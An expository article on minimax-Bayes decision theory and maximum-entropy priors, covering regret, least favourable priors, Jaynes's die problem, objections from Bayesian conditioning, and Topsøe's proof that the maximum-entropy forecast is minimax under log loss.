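# Maximum-entropy priors, entropy penalties on policies, and minimax-Bayes decision making

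## Priors, regret and the game against Nature

In Bayesian decision theory, a decision maker assigns a probability to each way the world might be and takes the course of action with the lowest expected loss. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. People have long disagreed about how to choose it when the decision maker knows almost nothing. The usual default is a uniform prior, which gives every possibility the same probability, or more generally a maximum-entropy prior, the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. In minimax-Bayes decision theory, an imaginary opponent named Nature instead picks the prior to hurt the decision maker as much as possible, and the decision maker looks for the policy that does best against that choice.

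Entropy is also used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers there penalise a policy for choosing its actions too predictably. They also use maximum entropy in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what rewards someone was pursuing. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, remark that nobody had explicitly connected these practices with the minimax-Bayes literature. A maximum-entropy prior spreads out beliefs about the world, while an entropy penalty spreads out the agent's actions.

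### States, acts and losses

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, illustrates a decision problem with an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of N manufactured units, an unknown proportion p of which are defective. The proportion p is the state of the world, meaning the unknown that matters to the decision. Accepting and rejecting are the acts. The loss is a number for each pair of state and act, low for accepting a good lot and high for accepting a bad one. Checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector tests a sample first. A policy is a rule, settled in advance, that assigns an act to every sample the inspector might see. It may use chance, such as a coin toss when the sample is borderline. Without data, a policy is just an act or a random mixture of acts.

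Each policy has an expected loss in each state. If one policy does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, there is little to say for the worse one, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the rule against choosing it close to universally accepted. Among the policies that survive this test, he adds, there is no clearly best way to choose. One approach is to average over states. Given a prior π, the expected loss of an act a is

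L(π, a) = Σ π(θ) L(θ, a), summed over the states θ,

and the Bayes act is the act that makes this sum smallest. Another approach is to ask for tolerable performance in every state. The minimax act is the one whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. Wald had little faith in priors as descriptions of anything. In many problems, he wrote, one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. In that situation the minimax solution seemed to him a generally reasonable one.

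Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it too has a meaning in terms of loss. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution q over possible outcomes, and outcome x occurs. The log loss is −log q(x): a confident forecast costs little if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. If outcomes really follow a distribution P with probabilities p(x), the forecaster can do no better on average than to announce P itself, and the expected loss is then

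H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the Shannon entropy of P. With logarithms to base 2, an even chance between two outcomes has entropy 1 and a 90–10 chance has entropy of about 0.47. A maximum-entropy distribution is therefore the one under which even the best forecaster does worst. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, start from this reading and extend it to other loss functions under the name of generalised entropy.

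### Regret

A worst-case criterion applied to raw losses can focus entirely on states that are bad whatever one does. Suppose act A loses 0 in environment 1 and 30 in environment 2, while act B loses 9 and 20. The minimax act for loss is B, because its worst loss is 20 against 30 for A, and no mixture of the two improves on 20. The extra 9 that B loses in environment 1 does not affect the choice. Nature's most damaging prior puts all its weight on environment 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues point to an extreme case in reinforcement learning, where an unrestricted Nature could choose a prior under which all rewards are zero. All policies are then equally bad, so the criterion gives no guidance.

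The regret of an act is its loss minus the loss of the best act for the true environment, so it excludes loss that no act could have avoided. In the example, the best losses in the two environments are 0 and 20, so A has regrets of 0 and 10, and B has regrets of 9 and 0. An act's largest regret is, in Manski's phrase, its "maximum distance from optimality across all states". Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior.

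Switching from loss to regret makes no difference to a decision maker with a fixed prior, because the subtracted amount depends on the environment and, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out, not on the decision maker's choice. Under a uniform prior, A and B have expected losses of 15 and 14.5 and expected regrets of 5 and 4.5, so B is better by 0.5 either way. Against Nature the switch matters a great deal, because environment 2 was the only threat when the stakes were losses, whereas with regret each environment threatens one of the acts.

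### Wald's game

Wald outlined his theory in 1939 and by 1945 had recognised its link with game theory. John von Neumann had analysed zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain and each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In Wald's version, the experimenter picks a policy, Nature picks the true state, and Nature wins the experimenter's expected loss. Nature may also pick the state at random, and the probabilities it uses are a prior, which need not represent anybody's belief. Wald admitted that the analogy fails at one point, since we can hardly say that Nature wants to maximise anyone's losses, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. For those who disagreed, he also argued that game theory yields theorems about which policies are worth considering.

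The outcome depends on who sees what. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, sets out two lopsided versions of the game. In one, the decision maker commits to a policy and Nature sees it before moving. Nature then has no need to randomise. A single worst environment will do, because an average over environments can never exceed its largest term. The least that the decision maker can hold the damage to is the upper value of the game,

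min over policies of (max over priors of expected loss),

and a policy that achieves it is a minimax policy. In the other version Nature commits to a prior and the decision maker sees it. The decision maker replies with a Bayes policy, a policy with the lowest expected loss under that prior. Nature can foresee this, and so picks the prior under which even the Bayes policy does worst. That is the least favourable prior, and the loss it produces is the lower value,

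max over priors of (min over policies of expected loss).

Seeing the other player's move can only help, so the lower value never exceeds the upper one. Minimax-Bayes theory studies the simultaneous game, in which neither player sees the other's move. If the lower and upper values are equal, that number is the value of the game, and it does not matter who moves first. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that they are equal when there are finitely many states and finitely many policies to mix between. Problems in which the decision maker acts many times need a further argument. In a finite game, the minimax policy is also a Bayes policy against the least favourable prior, whether outcomes are measured as losses or regrets.

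A policy is minimax if it is a Bayes policy against some prior π and also an equaliser, meaning that its expected loss is the same, say c, whatever Nature does. Any other policy has an average loss of at least c under π, and its worst-case loss is at least as large as its average, so no policy can guarantee a loss below c. The prior π is also least favourable, because under any other prior the equaliser's expected loss is still c, so the Bayes policy's is at most c. A minimax policy need not be an equaliser. Kempthorne shows that a Bayes policy against π is minimax if π puts weight only on states where the policy's expected loss is highest.

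Some sources, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution*, use "least favourable" for the prior that is worst for one given policy. Wald's least favourable prior is instead the one that is worst for a decision maker who can choose a policy in response to it. The two priors can be quite different.

### Two environments and two acts

Return to the regrets of 0 and 10 for A, and 9 and 0 for B. Let p be the prior probability of environment 1. Act A then has an expected regret of 10(1 − p) and act B of 9p. A decision maker who knows p takes the smaller of the two. As p rises from zero, that smaller number climbs along 9p while B is the better act, then falls along 10(1 − p) once A has overtaken it. Nature wants the peak, which is where the two lines cross:

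10(1 − p) = 9p, so p = 10/19, or about 0.526.

The expected regret there is 90/19, or about 4.74. This is the lower value of the game.

Let q be the probability that the decision maker plays A. The expected regret is 9(1 − q) in environment 1 and 10q in environment 2. Raising q reduces the first and increases the second, so the worst-case regret is smallest when they are equal, at q = 9/19. The regret is then 90/19 in both environments, which makes the mixture an equaliser. The upper and lower values agree, so the value of the game is 90/19.

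| Policy | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Expected regret, uniform prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Always B | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| A with probability 9/19, otherwise B | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The agreement depends on randomisation. If the decision maker had to commit to A or B outright, the best guarantee would be 9, from B, while Nature moving first could still secure only 4.74. The agreement also requires Nature to choose the environment before the coin lands. Nature gains nothing from knowing that the decision maker plays A with probability 9/19, but if it can choose after seeing the coin, the worst case is again 10 for A or 9 for B. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) makes the general point that there is no incentive to randomise when Nature moves after the outcome of the randomisation.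 The vocabulary also needs care, because the worst prior for a single action is far from 10/19. It is certainty of environment 1 for B and certainty of environment 2 for A.

The uniform prior is very close to the least favourable one, 0.5 against 0.526, and their entropies are almost equal, at 1 and about 0.998 in base 2. But the Bayes act under the uniform prior is B, which has a worst-case regret of 9, nearly twice the value of the game. Moving the prior closer to 10/19 does not gradually reduce the worst case, because the Bayes act is B for every p below 10/19 and A, whose worst-case regret is 10, for every p above it. So a prior can be close to the least favourable one while its deterministic Bayes act is far from minimax. For someone who partly trusts the uniform prior, the mixture only raises expected regret under that prior from 4.5 to 4.74, and it cuts the worst case from 9 to 4.74.

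Knowing the least favourable prior exactly is also not enough to identify the minimax policy. At p = 10/19 both acts have an expected regret of 90/19, as does every mixture of them, so "always A" and "always B" are both Bayes policies against that prior. To find the minimax policy, the decision maker must also require that regret be equal in the two environments. Grünwald and Dawid give a simpler case, in which someone must guess which of two outcomes will occur and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Nature's worst distribution is fifty-fifty, and every way of guessing is equally good against it, but only a fair coin toss is minimax. They write that finding the maximum-entropy distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the right act there. A proof in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) contains another example, a choice between two medical or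 policy treatments. Nature mixes evenly between mean outcomes of (0, 1/2) and (1, 1/2), and every treatment rule is then a best response. Such ties do not arise when the Bayes act is unique, as it is for forecasts under log loss.

### Policies in unknown environments

In reinforcement learning, the unknown is a whole environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward for each state and action, and a horizon, the number of steps before the process ends. "State" now has a second meaning, because a state within an MDP is the agent's situation at a given moment, which the agent can observe. The unknown state of the world, over which the prior is defined, is the MDP itself.

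A policy gives a probability to each action after each history of states and actions. Kleine Buening and colleagues call it memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. The history is of little use to an agent that knows its MDP, but an agent that doesn't can learn from it which MDP it is probably in, and so needs an adaptive policy, one whose actions may depend on the whole history. The loss is minus the total reward. The regret of a policy in an MDP is the expected total reward of the best policy for that MDP minus the policy's own expected total reward. Two MDPs with a single state, a single step and different rewards would reproduce the example of A and B.

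For any prior over MDPs, some deterministic policy is optimal, though it may depend on the whole history. A Bayesian with a fixed prior therefore never has to randomise. But such a policy is only a best response to that prior, as B was to the uniform one, and may not solve the minimax problem. Solving that problem may require mixing deterministic policies. Drawing one of them at random before the first step is equivalent to following a single stochastic policy that draws its actions at random at each step.

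## Uniform and maximum-entropy priors as defaults

In the example of acts A and B, the uniform prior gave each environment a probability of 1/2 because nothing favoured one over the other. This follows the principle of indifference, usually associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, under which each of n possibilities gets a probability of 1/n when there is no reason to think any of them likelier than the rest. Laplace also applied the principle to unknown probabilities. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) quotes Laplace's rule that, for an event of unknown probability, "we may suppose all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely."

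The principle of indifference doesn't apply when you have information that favors some outcomes over others. If a gambler learns that a die averages 4.5 spots, where a fair one averages 3.5, he can no longer give each face a probability of 1/6, but many distributions have a mean of 4.5. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the one with the highest Shannon entropy among all the distributions that fit what you know. This is the principle of maximum entropy. If you know only the list of possibilities, it gives the uniform distribution, so indifference is a special case.

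Jaynes wanted priors to be objective in the sense that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Leonard Savage's "personalistic" school allowed them to differ without either being unreasonable. Jaynes restricted the rule to what he called testable information, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The mean is 4.5" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" is not.

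### The exponential form

Suppose a quantity has possible values x₁, …, xₙ, and the only information is that some function f of it has mean F. The task is to choose probabilities pᵢ that maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to two constraints, Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and looks for a stationary point of

J = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F).

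Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λ f(xᵢ) = 0. So log pᵢ is a constant plus λ f(xᵢ), and since the probabilities must sum to 1,

pᵢ = exp(λ f(xᵢ)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ exp(λ f(xⱼ)).

The remaining multiplier λ takes the value that makes the mean equal F. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this stationary point is the only maximum. Each additional mean-value constraint adds a term of the same form to the exponent. Without any mean-value constraints, the formula reduces to the uniform distribution.

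Substituting back gives the maximum entropy, H = log Z(λ) − λF. Grünwald and Dawid point out that a forecaster who announces the maximum-entropy distribution has an expected log loss of H under every distribution with mean F. This makes the forecast an equaliser, which is the basis of its minimax justification.

### A die with a mean of 4.5

Jaynes posed the die problem in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports an average of 4.5 spots. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Here f(n) = n, so each face's probability is the previous face's multiplied by a constant ratio, e^λ. A mean of 4.5 requires a ratio of about 1.4493, or λ ≈ 0.371. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) lists the resulting probabilities, which form the middle row below.

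| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Maximum Shannon entropy, mean 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Maximum logical entropy, mean 4.5 | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |

The entropy of the middle row is about 1.614 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with log 6 ≈ 1.792 nats for the fair die.

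The last row gives the distribution that maximises a different measure of spread, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the probability that two independent draws differ. Ellerman (2021) studies this measure in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*. Maximising it subject to the same mean makes the probabilities rise in equal steps instead of equal ratios. Ellerman shows that this distribution is the closest to uniform in Euclidean distance, while Jaynes's is the closest in KL divergence, the extra expected log loss from forecasting with the wrong distribution. Each is as spread out as possible by its own measure, but their probabilities for face 1 differ by more than a factor of two, so Jaynes needs a reason to prefer Shannon's formula.

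### Arguments for maximising Shannon entropy

Jaynes relied partly on Claude Shannon's theorem that −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the only measure of uncertainty that satisfies a few natural conditions. He also used a counting argument. Of the 6^M possible sequences of M tosses, M!/((Mf₁)! … (Mf₆)!) have faces occurring with frequencies f₁, …, f₆. For large M, the logarithm of that number, divided by M, approaches the entropy of the frequencies, so the frequencies with the most entropy can arise in the most ways. A die that shows only 3, 4, 5 and 6, equally often, also averages 4.5, but its entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.386. In 1,000 tosses, Jaynes's frequencies can arise from more than 10⁹⁰ times as many sequences as the frequencies of this second die.

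Jaynes concluded that if the information includes every constraint at work in the experiment, the maximum-entropy frequencies are by far the most likely to appear. If they persistently fail to appear, some constraint is missing. As a historical example, he noted that around 1900 real physical systems had less entropy than Josiah Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics predicted, and the missing constraint proved to be that energy comes in discrete levels. He also warned that the method reliably predicts only quantities for which it gives a sharply peaked distribution. In statistical mechanics, the enormous number of microscopic states produces peaks with a relative width of about 10⁻¹², but a single toss of a die produces no comparable peak.

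The counting argument works only if all sequences are equally likely, as they are for independent tosses of a fair die. Otherwise, the number of sequences that produce a result doesn't determine how likely that result is. Someone who suspects that the die is loaded has no reason to weigh the sequences equally.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead derived entropy maximisation from requirements that any consistent method of turning constraints into a distribution should satisfy. The method should give one answer, and that answer should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Nor should it depend on whether one handles information about independent systems, or about separate subsets of the possibilities, separately or together. For someone who starts from a prior q, the same requirements lead to minimising KL divergence from q. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, builds a similar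 derivation on practical grounds. He argues that if you believe two systems are independent and learn something about one, it should not matter whether you include the other in the analysis.

That requirement excludes logical entropy. For two dice, each with a known mean of 4.5, maximising the logical entropy of the pair makes the dice dependent, though nothing in the information links them. But Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, disputes the uniqueness claim, arguing that the proofs assume more than consistency. The axioms make a good case for Shannon's formula to someone who wants a general-purpose rule with this kind of independence, but they don't show that reasoning otherwise is self-contradictory.

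### The cube factory

All of this assumes that the list of possibilities is already fixed. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm depends on which quantity is given a uniform prior, even though the event and the state of ignorance are the same in each case. A uniform prior on side length gives 1/2, and one on the area of a face gives 1/4. A uniform prior on volume gives 1/8, because a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8.

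Maximising entropy does not determine which variable should have a uniform prior, because the obvious entropy formula for a continuous quantity, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, gives different values for different variables. For a cube with sides between 0 and 2 cm, a uniform distribution on side length has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69 when calculated over length. The same belief expressed as a distribution over volume has entropy log 24 − 2 ≈ 1.18, which is lower than the log 8 ≈ 2.08 of a uniform distribution on volume. Each uniform prior therefore maximises entropy only when entropy is calculated in its own variable.

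Jaynes thought maximum entropy was safe to use on discrete problems, and wrote that it "may prove to be the final solution" for them. But in 1986, van Enk reports, Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that one can describe the toss of a die in more detail by also recording one or two of the other visible sides. This detail seems irrelevant to which face lands uppermost, yet including it changes the maximum-entropy answer. The result therefore depends on the list of possibilities someone chooses before the calculation starts.

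### Reference measures, Jeffreys' priors and reference priors

Jaynes's repair for continuous quantities was to measure entropy relative to a reference measure m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) log (p(x)/m(x)) dx.

Since p and m transform in the same way, the entropy no longer depends on the choice of variable. The remaining difficulty is finding m. With no constraints beyond the range of x, the maximising p is proportional to m, so m is the prior for complete ignorance. Jaynes acknowledged this, calling the ambiguity in m "the ancient one which has always plagued Bayesian statistics".

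He proposed to find m from symmetry, by listing the changes that would leave an ignorant person facing an equivalent problem. If a change in the unit of length should make no difference, the density for a length L must be proportional to 1/L. This prior has the same form for volumes as for sides, because dV/V = 3 dL/L. But it puts infinite weight near zero, so the cube factory problem has no answer until a minimum side is set. The probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 0.85 if the minimum is 0.02 cm, and 0.70 if it is 0.2 cm. The symmetry was also not exact, because anyone who knows that sides never exceed 2 cm already knows something about scale.

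Harold Jeffreys derived a prior from the experiment instead. Let p(x|θ) be the probability of data x when the parameter is θ. The Fisher information,

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²],

measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to √I(θ). Changing the variable from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root changes by exactly the factor that a density must, and everyone who analyses the same experiment gets the same prior in any variable. (For forecasting under log loss, it is also asymptotically the least favourable prior.)

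Jeffreys' prior assumes that the experiment determines the prior. Someone who will measure the next cube's length with a ruler whose error has a fixed spread gets a uniform prior on length, and the answer 1/2. Someone who will measure its volume by dropping it in water, also with an error of fixed spread, gets a uniform prior on volume, and the answer 1/8. Both people know the same things about the factory. For a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) if the plan is to toss it a fixed number of times, and to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)) if the plan is to stop after a fixed number of heads.

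José Bernardo's reference prior, from 1979, is the prior under which the data can be expected to teach the most. It maximises the mutual information between parameter and data, which is the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, in the limit as the experiment is repeated indefinitely. Vangala (2025), in *Bayesimax Theory*, compares it with maximum entropy by means of the identity

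H(θ|X) = H(θ) − I(θ; X).

The left side is the uncertainty expected to remain after observing the data X, and I(θ; X) is the mutual information, which measures how informative the data are expected to be about θ. A maximum-entropy prior is chosen only to make H(θ) large, whereas a reference prior is chosen only to make I(θ; X) large. With a single parameter and a well-behaved model, Bernardo's reference prior is the same as Jeffreys' prior. With several parameters, the analyst must also rank them by importance, and the ranking can change the prior.

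For a coin about which one supposedly knows nothing, these approaches yield three different priors.

| Prior density for the chance θ of heads | Origin | Probability of a second head after one head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bayes and Laplace | 2/3 |
| proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | Jeffreys and Bernardo, fixed number of tosses | 3/4 |
| proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | Jaynes's symmetry argument | 1, as a limit |

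Jaynes defended the last of these priors with the example of a jar of an unlabelled chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist expects every other sample to dissolve too, so the uniform prior's probability of 2/3 for the next sample seems far too low. He took the uniform prior to describe someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and so knows that both can happen. On his account, each prior is right for some state of knowledge, so we have to define "knowing nothing" precisely before we can use any of these methods. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumously published book, he still called translating prior information into probabilities the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

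### Outcomes and parameters

Jaynes's die distribution is a distribution over outcomes, giving the probability of each face on the next toss. A prior over parameters is a distribution over the unknown chances that govern all the tosses. One can maximise entropy at either level, but the results are very different.

In the coin example, maximum entropy over the outcomes of N tosses gives each of the 2^N sequences the same probability. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4, and after ten heads in a row the probability of another is still 1/2. This distribution is equivalent to certainty that the coin is fair, so earlier tosses provide no information about later ones. A uniform prior over θ also gives 1/2 for heads on the first toss, but it gives 1/3 for two heads in a row and 11/12 for another head after ten. In reinforcement learning, the unknown MDP corresponds to θ, so a uniform prior over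 MDPs is a prior over parameters. Under such a prior, the probability of each next state depends on what the agent has seen, rather than always being equal.

van Enk does the same for the die. He considers distributions over the six unknown chances, requires an average of 4.5 spots, and maximises entropy there, using a constant reference measure. The probability of a six is then 0.380, where Jaynes had 0.347, and the standard deviation of the unknown chance of a six is 0.214. For a bet on one toss the standard deviation makes no difference. For a bet on two sixes in a row it does, because the right probability is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, here about 0.19. Squaring Jaynes's 0.347 gives 0.12. Jaynes accepted that his own solution applied only to a single toss and that it "does not, and cannot, make any statement about frequencies".

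### The conflict with Bayesian conditioning

When a Bayesian learns something, her new probabilities are her old ones conditional on what she learned. So her present probability for anything must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after learning, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that Jaynes's rule violates this requirement, except for people with a very strange belief.

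A three-sided die, which Caticha uses to discuss their paradox, makes it easy to compute. With no information, maximum entropy gives each face 1/3. If the mean is r, the probabilities are proportional to 1, t and t² for some positive t, so face 2 has the probability

t/(1 + t + t²) = 1/(1/t + 1 + t).

This is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when t = 1 (r = 2). If r is 2.5, the three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If r is 1.5, they are the same in reverse. So a person who thinks that she is about to learn the mean, and that 1.5 and 2.5 are equally likely, expects to give face 2 a probability of 0.268 whichever she hears. Her probability today should then be 0.268, but the rule sets it at 1/3. The two agree only if she is certain that the mean will be exactly 2. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) put the conclusion in terms of long-run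 averages, saying that the rule forces all the probability onto one value, though the person supposedly knows nothing about the die.

Compare someone who starts with a uniform prior over the three chances and conditions on the mean of a very long run of tosses.

| Mean of the tosses | Maximum entropy: faces 1, 2, 3 | Conditioning: faces 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
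| 2 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 2.5 | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 |

In the row for a mean of 2, faces 1 and 3 must have equal chances, and the chance of face 2 can be anything from 0 to 1. The uniform prior makes all those values equally likely, so their average is 1/2. A fair die, which gives face 2 a chance of 1/3, is only one of the dice with this mean. Over all possible means, the conditional probabilities of face 2 average to 1/3, as they should. Conditioning also favours the middle faces of a six-sided die. For a mean of 3.5, van Enk finds that it gives 0.193 to each of faces 3 and 4 and only 0.141 to each of faces 1 and 6, while Jaynes's rule gives 1/6 to every face.

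Defenders of Jaynes replied quickly. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, denied that there was any inconsistency and said the results demonstrated agreement with Bayes' theorem. Jaynes replied in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1978) that Friedman and Shimony had treated a statement about a probability distribution as if it were an event. A toss cannot make "the expected number of spots is 2.5" true or false, so there is nothing for Bayes' theorem to condition on. The statement restricts which distributions one may assign, and one then chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that remain.

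That answers the objection when the information is a restriction on distributions. But the Brandeis problem supplies data, since the average of many recorded tosses is an event like any other. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) was not satisfied by Jaynes's justification for going from "the tosses averaged 4.5" to "the expected value is 4.5". He also showed that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. Caticha defends maximum entropy but agrees that a sample average is experimental data and an expected value is not, though the two will probably be close in very large samples.

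The conflict remains even with a very large sample, as the table shows. If someone gives every sequence of tosses the same probability and then learns that the average was 4.5, conditioning gives a toss picked at random from the record close to Jaynes's probabilities. But giving every sequence the same probability amounts to being certain that the die is fair, so the *next* toss, which is what Jaynes asked about, still has a probability of 1/6 for each face.

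Caticha answers the three-sided paradox by distinguishing not knowing the mean from knowing nothing. If the faces are relabelled so that 1 counts as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, the same averaging argument lowers the probability of face 1 instead of face 2. The original labels are special only if one already knows that the mean number of spots is the relevant quantity for this die. In that case, 1/3 was the wrong starting point. Otherwise, there is no constraint to average over. This removes the contradiction, but the user must know which quantities matter before maximising entropy. In thermal physics, theory identifies the energy as the relevant quantity. With a die, the choice may depend on what somebody happened to write down. A commenter in the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* imagines a record that says only that 40 of 100 tosses showed a 1 or a 2. Maximum entropy then gives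 0.2 to each of those faces and 0.15 to each of the others, whereas a record of the mean would have produced an exponential curve.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014) observe in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* that people often update by maximising entropy instead of using Bayes' theorem, often with good results, but that the results sometimes seem unacceptable. A more cautious approach, which Jaynes also described in 1968, is to maximise entropy only once, to set the prior, and to use Bayes' theorem for all later evidence. This avoids a clash between the two methods over the later evidence, but the constraints and variables must still be chosen. Changing the measure of entropy doesn't remove the incompatibility with Bayesian updating either, since Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that it carries over to their generalised entropies.

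## When the maximum-entropy distribution is the minimax choice

Jaynes defended entropy maximisation by counting sequences, and Shore and Johnson defended it with axioms. Neither defence involves a forecaster's losses. Topsøe (1979) gave one that does, in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*. He described a game between Nature and someone who observes a physical system. Nature chooses a distribution over the system's states that is consistent with what the observer knows. The observer chooses a code, which assigns a string of binary digits to each state, and the observer's loss is the average length of the strings. In a code designed for a distribution q, the string for state x has about −log₂ q(x) digits. Average length is therefore expected log loss in base 2, and choosing a code amounts to announcing a forecast.

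Topsøe assumed that the set of allowed distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and that their entropies have a finite upper limit. He proved that the game then has a value, equal to that limit, and that the observer has exactly one optimal code. If some distribution in the set has the largest entropy, the optimal code is the one designed for it. So someone who knows only that the true distribution lies in the set minimizes worst-case log loss by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution.

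In 2004 Grünwald and Dawid remarked that this result seemed to have attracted little attention, and extended it to other losses. They write Γ (Gamma) for the set of allowed distributions. An act is Gamma-minimax if it minimizes the worst-case expected loss over Γ.

### Proof for a known mean

The proof is short when the only information is that some function f of the outcome has mean F. Let Γ contain every distribution with that mean, and let P* be the member of Γ with the exponential form

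p*(x) = exp(λ f(x)) / Z(λ).

With finitely many outcomes, P* exists whenever F lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of f. The log loss from announcing P* when x occurs is

−log p*(x) = log Z(λ) − λ f(x).

The log loss of P*, log Z(λ) − λf(x), is linear in f(x), so its average under a distribution P depends only on the mean of f under P. That mean is F for every P in Γ, so the expected log loss is log Z(λ) − λF for all of them, and P* is an equaliser. This constant equals the entropy H(P*), because P* is itself in Γ and the expected log loss of announcing P* when P* is true is its entropy.

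P* therefore has the highest entropy in Γ. For any other P in Γ, the entropy H(P) is the smallest expected log loss a forecaster can achieve under P. Announcing P* gives an expected log loss of H(P*) under P, so H(P) cannot be larger than H(P*). This argument gives the same answer as Lagrange's method, without calculus.

P* is also the Bayes act against itself, and an equaliser that is a Bayes act is minimax, as the first section showed. For any rival forecast q, inside or outside Γ, the argument given there yields

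max over P in Γ of E_P[−log q(X)] ≥ E_P*[−log q(X)] ≥ H(P*).

The second inequality is strict unless q is P*, so P* is the only minimax forecast. Topsøe also showed that the worst-case loss of any other forecast q exceeds H(P*) by at least the KL divergence of P* from q.

### The die again

For the die with a mean of 4.5, the log losses of Jaynes's forecast on faces 1 to 6 are 2.912, 2.541, 2.170, 1.799, 1.428 and 1.057 nats. They fall by λ ≈ 0.371 from each face to the next, so every distribution with a mean of 4.5 gives the same expected loss, about 1.614 nats, which is halfway between the losses on faces 4 and 5. The table compares Jaynes's forecast with the uniform forecast and the forecast from the previous section whose probabilities rise in equal steps. Every true distribution in the table has a mean of 4.5.

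| True distribution | Entropy | Loss of Jaynes's forecast | Loss of uniform forecast | Loss of equal-steps forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaynes's own | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.635 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often | 1.386 | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.541 |
| 4 and 5 equally often | 0.693 | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.505 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 6 | 0.611 | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.942 |

The equal-steps forecast does better than Jaynes's under two of these distributions, but it gives face 1 a probability of only 0.024, so its expected loss is high if that face is common. Equal losses are not enough to make a forecast minimax. The uniform forecast is also an equaliser, with a loss of log 6 whichever face comes up, but it is not minimax because it is not the Bayes act against any distribution with a mean of 4.5.

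In Topsøe's terms, recording the tosses in binary takes about 2.33 digits per toss with the code for Jaynes's distribution, compared with 2.58 with the code for a fair die. These are ideal lengths, which one can approach by encoding many tosses together. The saving is the same for every die that averages 4.5.

The guarantee applies to loss, not regret. If the die shows only 4 and 5, a forecaster who knew this would lose 0.693, so Jaynes's forecast has a regret of 0.921. Minimizing the worst-case regret is a different game, and the redundancy-capacity theorem of information theory applies to it.

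### Other losses have other entropies

Log loss is the natural measure in data compression. It is also natural for a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth of wealth. Most decisions have other consequences, so Grünwald and Dawid define the generalised entropy of a distribution P as the smallest expected loss that any act can achieve under P:

H(P) = min over acts a of L(P, a).

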